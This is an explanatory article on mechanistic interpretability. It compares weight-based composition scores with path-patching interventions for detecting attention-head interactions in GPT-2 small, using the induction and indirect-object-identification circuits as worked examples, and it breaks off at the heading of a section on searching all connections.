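# Predicting interactions between attention heads: weight scores compared with causal interventions

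## How attention heads interact, and the two ways to detect it

An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer has many heads, arranged in layers, and heads in later layers receive the outputs of heads in earlier layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside trained networks, have traced some abilities of language models to particular heads working in sequence.

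There are two ways to test whether one attention head influences a later one. The first is to multiply the heads' weights and check whether what the earlier head can write overlaps with what the later head can read. The second is to run the model on a prompt, change what the earlier head sends to the later one, and measure the effect. The two methods do not always agree, and understanding why requires knowing how a head computes its output.

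### What a head does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, each token position has a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the standard test case for this work, the vector has 768 numbers. It starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position, then passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. MLPs process information within a position and attention moves it between positions, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) put it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

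Each attention head or MLP computes a vector and adds it to the residual stream, the running total at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which supplied most of the vocabulary in this area. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it. At any point the stream is therefore exactly a sum, with one term for each earlier component, so one can pick out a single head's term and follow it. Below, the earlier head of a pair is the writer and the later head is the reader.

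A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. In GPT-2 small each is 768 × 64. From the stream vector $x_i$ at the current position the head computes a query, and from each vector $x_j$ at that position or before it a key, both 64 numbers long. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

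A function named softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds the following vector to the stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies and writes. Both are 768 × 768, but each is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most 64. The head's queries, keys and values each depend on only a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and its output lies in another such subspace.

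Elhage and colleagues note that with slices that small, two heads can easily use slices that don't overlap. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only twelve mutually perpendicular slices of 64, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Some heads that don't interact will therefore overlap, so overlap alone doesn't show that two heads interact.

A label such as L8H10 means head 10 in layer 8, counting both from zero. A writer must be in an earlier layer than its reader, so GPT-2 small has 66 × 144 = 9,504 possible writer-reader pairs.

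### Three kinds of composition

A writer head's output can enter a reader head through the reader's queries, keys or values. These three routes are called Q-, K- and V-composition, and they follow algebraically from separating one writer's contribution from the rest of the residual stream. The derivation here follows *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026).

Let $u_i$ be the average of the stream vectors that the writer takes in at position $i$, weighted by its attention. The writer's output there is $o_i = W_{OV}^{w} u_i$. Write $\bar{x}_i$ for everything else in the stream, so that $x_i = \bar{x}_i + o_i$, and do the same at position $j$. With both substituted, the reader's attention score becomes:

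$$8\,s_{ij} = (\bar{x}_i + o_i)^\top\, W_{QK}^{r}\, (\bar{x}_j + o_j)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

- $\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, \bar{x}_j$ does not involve the writer.
- $\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, o_j$ has the writer's output at position $j$, the one the reader may attend to, so it enters through the key. This is K-composition. Since $o_j$ is itself $W_{OV}^{w} u_j$, the weights behind this term are the product $W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$.
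- $o_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, \bar{x}_j$ has the writer's output at position $i$, where the reader forms its query. This is Q-composition, and the product behind it is $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top W_{OV}^{w}$.
- $o_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, o_j$ has the writer on both sides at once. Wang proves that its normalized strength can never exceed that of either one-sided channel, and finds that in GPT-2 small it reaches at most 0.35 of the weaker of the two, so the usual count leaves it out.

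V-composition appears in the reader's output, not in its attention score. In the output, the same substitution yields the extra term $\sum_j A_{ij}^{r}\, W_{OV}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}\, u_j$. The reader moves information that the writer has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two heads' patterns) and its own OV matrix (the product of the two OV matrices). Q- and K-composition, which alter where the reader attends, have no similar reduction.

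| Kind | Where the writer's output enters | Matrix product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition | reader's keys | $W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$ | previous-token head to induction head |
| Q-composition | reader's queries | $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top W_{OV}^{w}$ | S-inhibition head to name mover head |
| V-composition | reader's values | $W_{OV}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$ | duplicate-token head to S-inhibition head |

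With three kinds for each pair, GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate connections between heads.

The expansion omits biases, layer normalization, and the writer's indirect effects. Omitting biases, the constant offsets that real heads add to their queries and keys, is harmless because they can be absorbed by appending a constant 1 to every stream vector, as Franco and Crovella (2024) do in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. Layer normalization is harder to handle because it rescales the stream before each head reads it, so removing a writer also changes the scale of everything that remains. The terms above capture only the writer's direct effect, since $\bar{x}$ includes the outputs of any MLPs and heads in between, which may themselves depend on the writer's output.

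K-composition can make a head's behaviour look senseless. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", where the later head's keys read it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits their view that the later head links a place to something that does not belong with it. The swap tests the later head's query, but the researchers identified the earlier head from its attention and its OV matrix, and did not report removing it.

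### Two reference circuits

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Researchers usually test methods for finding head interactions on two circuits, because they already have a fair idea of which heads do what in these circuits.

The simpler one performs induction, which means that if A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, it predicts B. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and has just reached "Harry" again. A previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it, has already written at the position of "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". An induction head at the second "Harry" forms a query for positions preceded by "Harry", finds a matching key at "Potter", attends there and copies "Potter" into the prediction. The induction head needs the previous-token head because "Potter" and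 the second "Harry" start out with no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

That is K-composition, the most basic design. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also describes a version in GPT-2 that works through the queries. In this version, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

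The second circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, not the author of the communication map), traced the behaviour to 26 heads. The main line runs as follows:

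1. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write down where it was.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) are active at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and bring that information forward, so the duplicate-token heads feed their values.
3. Name mover heads, also at the last token, attend to names and copy them into the prediction. The S-inhibition heads feed their queries, which steers their attention away from John and leaves Mary.

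Previous-token and induction heads form a side branch that does the same job as the duplicate-token heads. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues measured this using the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which normally averages about 3.55. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output that carried an unrelated name but the right position, the difference fell to 2.45. With the right name and the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured John.

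In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the three known connections in the table, one of each kind from these two circuits, to study how heads communicate through a few directions in the residual stream.

### A permitted channel and a measured effect

Every term in the expansion combines matrix products, which don't depend on the prompt, with the vectors $u$ and $\bar{x}$, which do. A weight score uses only the matrix products, so it describes a channel that the weights permit, or, as Wang says of the communication map, "potential connectivity, not traffic". The composition score, for instance, compares the size of a matrix product with the sizes of the two matrices multiplied to form it.

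An intervention such as path patching measures an effect on chosen prompts. Path patching replaces what one head sends to a later head with its value from another prompt. Unlike a weight score, the measured effect depends on the actual vectors in the model on those prompts and on everything the model does afterwards with the change.

Weight scores and causal interventions can disagree. A writer may have a strong channel to a reader but, on a given prompt, attend to nothing of interest and write almost nothing. Or the matrix product may be small on average over all directions, while the writer's output on this prompt lies along the one direction that reaches the reader. Even a sizeable contribution to the attention score may change nothing, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so attention does not change if a writer raises the score of every position by the same amount.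 For this reason, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, judge a contribution by how far it raises one position's score relative to those of competing positions.

Looking at activations to see which writers contribute anything doesn't help much either. Franco and Crovella report that most earlier heads write at least some component into any given reader's query or key slice, so a nonzero contribution isn't enough to identify an interaction.

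The two methods also cover different routes. A matrix product represents the direct path from writer to reader. Wang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed during path patching but let the MLPs in between recompute, so the effect they measure includes anything that travels from the writer through an MLP to the reader. This difference alone could explain a gap between the weight score and the patching effect.

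The two methods also differ in scope. Results from specific inputs depend on those inputs, whereas the weights are the same for all of them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) give this as a reason to study weights in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The query-based version of induction is an example of the difference. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the induction heads' queries on IOI prompts and found no significant effect. This is good evidence about IOI prompts but little evidence about how GPT-2 processes other text. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

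Given a writer, a reader and one of the three kinds of composition, can we use a number computed from the weights to predict how much will change, on prompts of a given sort, if we alter that connection?

### Three meanings of "functional interaction"

"How much will change" still needs an object, and the literature uses at least three.

The measured effect can be a change in the reading head's attention. Merullo and colleagues use an inhibition score, the name mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which runs from 1 (all on "Mary") to −1 (all on the first "John"). Franco and colleagues count a contribution as causal if removing it, with others like it, pushes a chosen attention weight below a threshold. Measuring attention is the closest match to the algebra of Q- and K-composition, but it cannot detect V-composition, because new values leave the reading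 head's attention unchanged.

The effect measured may instead be the change in the reader's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. This measure covers all three kinds of composition. A writer can also change the reader's attention while barely changing its output. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads often attend to a default token when nothing matches, and that the value vector at such a token is small, so shifting attention from one default token to another has little effect on the output.

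An intervention's effect can also be measured on the model's answer, as Wang and colleagues do to score connections in IOI. With this measure, the rest of the network can hide an effect. When they replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads with averages at the same time, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. This small drop understates the role of the three heads, which are the main source of the answer in an intact run.

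Heads that interact in one sense may therefore not interact in the next. Some studies check more than one sense. Wang and colleagues found that patching the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers' queries both lowered the logit difference and moved attention from Mary to the first John. Franco and Crovella define connections by their effect on the reader's attention score, then test separately whether those connections affect performance on IOI, which they generally do. A weight score for Q- or K-composition bears most directly on attention. Grading it against the model's answer also tests it on two further steps about which it contains no information.

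## The case for reading interactions from the weights

Elhage and colleagues defined the composition score in the same way for all three kinds of composition:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the writer's OV matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The reader matrix $R$ is $W_{QK}^{r}$ for K-composition, its transpose $(W_{QK}^{r})^\top$ for Q-composition, and $W_{OV}^{r}$ for V-composition. The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying all of a head's weights by the same number leaves it unchanged.

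Although K-composition concerns the reader's keys, the reader matrix is the whole QK matrix rather than $W_K^{r}$ alone. Wang's reason is that $W_K^{r}$ would count a key direction in full even if no query matches it, and such a direction adds nothing to any attention score. The QK matrix gives it almost no weight.

### The score as an average of squared cosines

Singular value decomposition splits a head's matrix into at most 64 rank-one pieces. Each piece takes the component of its input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

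Let the reader have input directions $v_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$, and the writer output directions $a_\ell$ with singular values $s_\ell$. Whatever the writer puts along $a_\ell$ reaches the reader's direction $v_k$ in proportion to the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between them. The squared norm of the product is therefore

$$\lVert RW\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} \big(\sigma_k\, s_\ell \cos\theta_{k\ell}\big)^2$$

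The squared norms of $R$ and $W$ are the sums of their squared singular values. Dividing by both gives an identity that Wang and Yamagiwa and colleagues each derive:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k'} \sigma_{k'}^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell'} s_{\ell'}^2}$$

The $p_k$ and the $q_\ell$ each sum to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. A pair of directions has a large weight if the writer writes strongly along one and the reader amplifies the other.

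Good scores are therefore small numbers. Suppose both heads weight their 64 directions equally, and the writer's output subspace is exactly the reader's input subspace. This is the most that two such heads can overlap, yet $C^2$ is only 1/64 and $C$ is 0.125. A score of 1 is possible only if each head has a single direction and the two coincide.

The other end of the scale is the score expected by chance. If one head's subspace is rotated at random, the squared cosine between a direction in it and a direction in the other head's subspace averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, because the squared cosines between a direction and $d$ perpendicular axes sum to one. $C^2$ is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so its expected value is also exactly $1/d$, however the terms are weighted. For GPT-2 small that is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

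If the same two heads share one direction exactly and everything else is perpendicular, the squared score is 1/4,096 and $C$ is about 0.016, less than half the chance level. The reader still receives everything the writer puts along the shared direction, so a low score can hide a narrow channel that works perfectly well. Merullo and colleagues designed the decomposed composition score to detect such channels. It uses one rank-one piece of a head, called a component, in place of the head's whole matrix.

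Yamagiwa and colleagues put the difficulty in terms of inputs. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the root-mean-square length of its output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Real residual-stream vectors favour some directions heavily, so the score averages over inputs unlike those the model meets. (Their own measure, the projection kernel, drops the singular values but does not use activations either.)

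### From a score to a z-score

Elhage and colleagues corrected for chance by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Wang also works out how far the squared score would scatter under random rotation:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big)$$

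The formula is exact. The scatter is wider when fewer directions carry most of a head's weight, so each pair's score is judged against the scatter for that pair.

For most pairs of heads, the standard deviation of $C^2$ under random orientation is small compared with its mean, so even a modest increase over chance gives a large z-score. The connection from L4H7 to L8H10 has a z-score of 15.7, far outside what random orientation produces. A perfectly perpendicular writer and reader would score −36 on the same pair's scale, so the pair's $C^2$ is only about 44% above chance. A large z-score is strong evidence that training arranged the two heads relative to each other, but the connection can still be modest.

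### Why start from the weights

Most circuit research begins with a behaviour. Researchers notice that a model can do a task, write prompts for it, and trace the result back to a few heads. Wang instead proposes scoring every connection without first choosing a behaviour, then looking for known circuits in the result.

Weight scores are computed without running the model on prompts, so they don't depend on which prompts a researcher chooses. This helps most with rare behaviours. If two heads interact only when a text contains legal citations, a researcher testing ordinary sentences would miss the interaction, but could still compute a score for the pair from their weights without thinking to test legal citations.

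Merullo and colleagues suggest that substantial connections found in the weights "without requiring any data" could guide the search for circuits, so that researchers would not have to find each one from scratch. The first induction heads are an early example. Elhage and colleagues looked closely at certain heads of a two-layer model because those heads had above-chance K-composition with an earlier head, and only then worked out what they did.

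That episode also shows how a weight analysis can go wrong. The published diagram of composition scores contained an error, which its makers later corrected. To save time, their software reordered the matrices in a product. This preserves the product's trace and eigenvalues but not its Frobenius norm. The faulty score happened to respond strongly to induction and filter out other composition, so the diagram looked cleaner than it should have. In the corrected diagram, the connection from the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

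The method is also cheap. Wang built the map of GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Most of that map consists of connections between individual MLP neurons, and the head-to-head scores alone took a tenth of a second. Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices for each pair would be much slower, but the norm of the product can be had exactly from smaller ones. For K-composition:

$$\lVert W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top G_Q\, X\, G_V\big), \qquad X = (W_K^{r})^\top W_O^{w}$$

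Here $G_Q = (W_Q^{r})^\top W_Q^{r}$ and $G_V = (W_V^{w})^\top W_V^{w}$, and all the matrices on the right are 64 × 64. The computation per pair falls by a factor of 144. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with about 55 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, has 1.5 million candidate connections between heads. Computing its full map took 11 minutes.

### What the map of GPT-2 small contains

The census compares each of the 28,512 candidate connections with chance. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance, and each group's median z-score.

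| Kind | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% (median +16) | 34% (median −8) |
| Q-composition | 61% (median +18) | 27% (median −7) |
| V-composition | 25% (median +15) | 65% (median −10) |

In a randomly initialized model of the same shape, Wang found about 2% of pairs above chance and about 2% below for every kind of composition, so training causes nearly all of the departures from chance. Checkpoints of two Pythia models show the order in which these departures appear. In Pythia-160m, 61% of K-composition pairs were already above chance after a thousand training steps, and almost none were below. The share below chance grew later, reaching 27% by the end of training.

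When a pair of heads scores below chance, the subspace one head writes to and the subspace the other reads from are closer to perpendicular than random subspaces would be. Wang calls these pairs avoidant. They dominate V-composition in all seven models mapped, and Wang cannot say why. This pattern agrees with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who saw no significant V-composition in the small two-layer model.

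A pair of heads that scores above chance does not necessarily have a working connection. Averaged over the three kinds of connection, 47% of candidate pairs score above chance, and a model in which half of all possible connections mattered would have few if any distinct circuits. Random orientation is a weak baseline for trained weights because many heads use the same directions in the residual stream, and any two that do will overlap.

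Wang's stricter selection therefore compares trained pairs with each other. It divides the candidates into 33 groups by kind of composition and distance in layers, and measures how far each pair's score lies above its group's median, relative to the group's spread. It estimates the spread from the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme pairs hardly affect. A standard correction for testing many pairs at once sets the cut-off at about three standard deviations.

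Of the 28,512 candidate edges, 1,051 (3.7%) are selected. Another robust measure of spread selects almost the same set, with 987 edges, 986 of which are on the original list. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead removes 61% of the edges, because the strongest pairs inflate both statistics.

This selection links a larger share of distant head pairs than close ones: 12.5% of those eleven layers apart, compared with 6.4% of those one layer apart. Heads in the first two layers mostly feed many later heads, and heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive. The map also identifies the known connections into the induction heads without using any prompts.

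The correction is meant to keep false discoveries to 5% of the selected edges, where "false" means only that a pair belongs to the ordinary bulk of its group. The calculation assumes that real channels are too rare to affect that bulk, which would not hold in a group where most pairs interact.

### What a zero score guarantees

At the bottom of the scale the weights support a much firmer conclusion. Take the K-composition term from the expansion of the attention score, and write $M$ for the product $W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{w}$. The writer's contribution through the key is

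$$t_{ij} = \tfrac18\, \bar{x}_i^\top M\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is what the writer takes in at position $j$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is the rest of the stream at position $i$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and a matrix never stretches a vector by more than its Frobenius norm. So

$$|t_{ij}| \le \tfrac18\, \lVert \bar{x}_i\rVert\, \lVert M\rVert_F\, \lVert u_j\rVert = \tfrac18\, C\, \lVert W_{QK}^{r}\rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{w}\rVert_F\, \lVert \bar{x}_i\rVert\, \lVert u_j\rVert$$

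The same argument works for Q-composition. For V-composition, let $M = W_{OV}^{r}W_{OV}^{w}$ instead. Attention weights sum to one, so the vector that the writer adds to the reader's output is at most $\lVert M\rVert_F$ times as long as the longest $u_j$.

If $C$ is zero, $M$ is zero and the contribution is zero on every possible input. The term with the writer on both sides is also zero, because it can't be stronger than either one-sided channel. Testing a finite set of prompts can't establish this, because the model might behave differently on an untested prompt.

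This should rarely apply, because exact zeros are unlikely in trained weights, and the avoidant pairs are far from zero. Their median z-score for K-composition is −8. If the scatter is similar to that in the example above, where a perpendicular pair would score −36, then $C^2$ for a pair at the median is only about a fifth below chance.

For real pairs, only the inequality holds, and the limit it sets depends on the raw norm of the product as well as the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the norms of QK matrices shrink with depth while those of OV matrices grow, so two pairs with equal scores can have different limits. The limit is also loose, because it allows for vectors pointing in the worst possible directions. It can rule out a large direct effect if the product is small enough, but a large product doesn't imply a large effect.

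Because of layer normalization, a writer can affect a reader even when their weights have a zero product. Before a head reads a stream vector $x$, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is the same operation for all inputs, so one can multiply the centring and learned scaling into the reader's weights beforehand, which is called folding, and move the constant into the biases. The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains, and it depends on the writer's output because that output is part of $x$. A writer with a zero product therefore adds nothing that the reader can read, but it can still change the scale of what the reader gets from other components.

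The writer's effect on $\sigma$ is usually small. Adding an output a tenth as long as the rest of the stream raises $\sigma$ by about 0.5% if the two are perpendicular and by 10% if they point the same way. A change in $\sigma$ at the reader's own position makes its attention slightly sharper or flatter, while changes at the positions it may attend to can shift its attention between them.

Wang notes that the factor does not change the ranking of writers into a fixed reader, because it is the same for everything the reader takes in at a given position. Elhage and colleagues point out that paths through different sets of layers are still hard to compare. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the scores on both original and preprocessed weights and observed that folding also changes the scores themselves, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both prepared the weights in the same way.

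Wang's scores omit biases, so they miss part of the channel. A constant added to a reader's queries makes it favor some keys regardless of the current token, and a writer's output can affect which keys it favors. The zero guarantee still holds as long as the thin query and value matrices have full rank, because a zero product then means that the reader's key weights cannot pick up anything the writer writes.

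### Influences the score leaves out

The Pythia models and many newer ones use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The attention score then contains $W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^\top$, where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens, so there is a different QK matrix for each distance. Merullo and colleagues concluded that Q- and K-composition scores can't be calculated for such models. They suggested scoring the query and key matrices separately but did not try it. Yamagiwa and colleagues later used such a score as a baseline, including on Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small rotary model. V-composition is unaffected because it doesn't involve queries or keys.

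Wang scores the Pythia models without the rotation in the formula, so the scores strictly describe a token attending to itself, the only case where the rotation has no effect. The error is limited because the rotation acts inside the head, after the query and key weights have projected the residual stream. It cannot recover directions that those weights map to zero. With full-rank matrices, a score of zero without the rotation therefore means a score of zero at every distance, but a score above zero may rise or fall as the distance changes.

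Grouped-query attention, also common in recent models, is less of an obstacle. Each head has its own query weights, but several heads share one set of key and value weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues handled this in Qwen2 by repeating the shared weights for each head, and got many ties when they used the projection kernel to rank heads as receivers. The composition score should produce fewer ties, since it multiplies the shared key matrix by each head's own query matrix and the shared value matrix by its own output matrix. But heads in a group can't read fully independently, so treating them as independent overstates the number of separate connections in the model.

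MLP layers are a larger gap, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged when they left them out. Even if the direct product is zero, a writer can affect the reader by changing an MLP's output. No single matrix describes this route, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so the writer's effect on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs.

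Wang responds by scoring the connections from heads to neurons separately from those from neurons to heads. Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, and the map of GPT-2 small covers about ten million connections between heads and neurons. In one test that supports the neuron-to-head scores, disabling the 1,000 neurons with the strongest connections into five induction heads removed 19.5% of the model's gain from repeated text, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Still, strong connections into and out of a neuron don't establish that one head influences another, because that also depends on whether the neuron is active, which the weights alone don't determine.

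A third head can carry influence between two others in the same way. GPT-2 small has 380,160 ways to pick three heads in successively later layers, and the heads in each pick can compose in several ways. If the middle head only moves information, we can include its OV matrix in the product. But if the first head changes the middle head's attention, the effect passes through a softmax, which a matrix product can't represent.

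Even weak direct connections might matter if there are enough of them. Elhage and colleagues worried about this after dismissing V-composition in their two-layer model because its scores were low. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns held fixed, cutting off paths through more than a chosen number of heads, and compared the losses. They had to run the model to learn that all the two-head paths together made little difference to its predictions.

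## The case for causal intervention

The standard causal test for an interaction between two heads is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the IOI circuit.

### Path patching, step by step

Suppose the writer is L7H3, an S-inhibition head, and the reader is L9H9, a name mover head, and we want to know whether the writer affects the reader's queries. We need two prompts. The original is the sentence about Mary and John. The counterfactual prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, for instance "Alice and Tom went to the store. Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the prompt singles out one name as the answer. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

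1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original again, holding every head at its value from step 2 except L7H3, which gets its value from step 1. Let the MLPs and layer normalization recompute. Store the query that L9H9 would form from this altered stream.
4. Run the original once more with nothing held fixed, but give L9H9 the stored query. Its attention, its output and all later layers recompute. Record the change in its attention or in the model's answer.

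Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 isolates the connection between L7H3 and L9H9. Otherwise L7H3 could also affect L9H9 by changing the output of a head in layer 8, and the measurement would include that indirect effect.

The patch has a simple relation to the algebra of composition. Leave aside the MLPs and layer normalization, and let $o_i$ and $o_i'$ be the writer's outputs at the last position on the original and counterfactual prompts. The reader's attention score for position $j$ then changes by

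$$\Delta s_{ij} = \tfrac18\,(o_i' - o_i)^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, x_j = \tfrac18\,(u_i' - u_i)^\top (W_{OV}^{w})^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, x_j$$

The product of the two middle matrices is the transpose of the Q-composition product, and the composition score measures its size. The vectors on either side depend on the prompts.

Ablating the whole head is a less specific test, because replacing L7H3's output everywhere changes the input to every later head, every later MLP and the final prediction. A drop in performance then shows that the head matters, but not which reader its effect passes through. Effects through different readers can also cancel, since the test measures only their sum. Wang and colleagues found that two duplicate-token heads, L0H1 and L3H0, help the model's answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but appear to hurt it through the keys of those same heads.

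### A worked example: S-inhibition heads and name mover queries

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. They drew from 100 first names and about 20 places and objects, all one token long so that positions matched across prompts. They measured the logit difference between the two names and averaged each path patching result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

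Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output, first patching the direct path to it from each head at the last token. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 caused a large rise, so in a normal run those two heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They called these negative name movers.

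The next step was to find what the name movers depend on. Wang and colleagues considered only the queries. They left out the values because the name movers seem to copy whatever name they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but they did not test either by patching the values or keys.

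Wang and colleagues then patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching the path from L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 or L8H10 lowered the logit difference. They call the drop significant and plot its size for each head, but do not list the numbers. When they patched all four paths together, the name movers' attention moved from Mary towards the first John, as expected if these heads steer the name movers away from the subject.

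To learn what information the four heads send, Wang and colleagues switched to replacing the heads' whole outputs. When the replacement outputs pointed to the wrong name in the wrong position, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so John's logit exceeded Mary's by about as much as Mary's had exceeded John's. Across six such replacements, the sum of a term for position information (±2.31) and a term for name information (±0.99) fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. These figures include the four heads' effects through every component that reads their output, so they don't measure the strength of the connection to the name movers' queries alone.

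In path patching into the S-inhibition heads, the strongest effects came from two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, acting through the S-inhibition heads' values. Replacing the output of these earlier heads with output carrying a different position had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' own output, while output carrying different names but the same position had less than 8%. So the position information comes from the earlier heads, and the S-inhibition heads pass it on.

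### What to put in place of the writer's output

Path patching is a form of edge ablation. In edge ablation, a researcher removes or replaces what one attention head sends to another and leaves the first head's other connections unchanged. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt, and each choice tests something different.

Replacing the writer's output with zeros tests what happens if the reader gets nothing from the writer. This removes the information in that output, but also any constant part that later components may rely on. Wang and colleagues tried zeroing whole heads and found the results noisy.

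Replacing an activation with its average keeps the constant part and removes what varies, so it tests whether the variation matters. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They did this separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

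Replacing a value with one from another prompt, called a resampled or counterfactual replacement, tests whether the connection carries the difference between the two prompts. The model actually produces such values, whereas it may never produce a zero or an average. This is the main reason *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), bases its evaluations on such replacements.

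Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, showed how much the choice can matter. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", after which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Then they altered the input to one head at a time, either by adding random noise or by substituting a different number:

| Head altered | Chance of a number, with noise | Chance of a number, with another number |
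|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that L5H6 and L6H1 help recognize that the token is a number. Noise destroys that information, while swapping one number for another preserves it. Both results are valid, so a researcher should include these two heads when studying why the model continues with a number, but ignore them when studying how it uses the number's size.

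The direction of the replacement also affects what the intervention tests. Putting a counterfactual value into the original run tests whether the connection is necessary for the behaviour, while putting the original value into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither the effect of restoring a component by patching nor the effect of ablating it bounds the other. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation, including the replacement value, the direction and the token positions.

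### Searching all the connections

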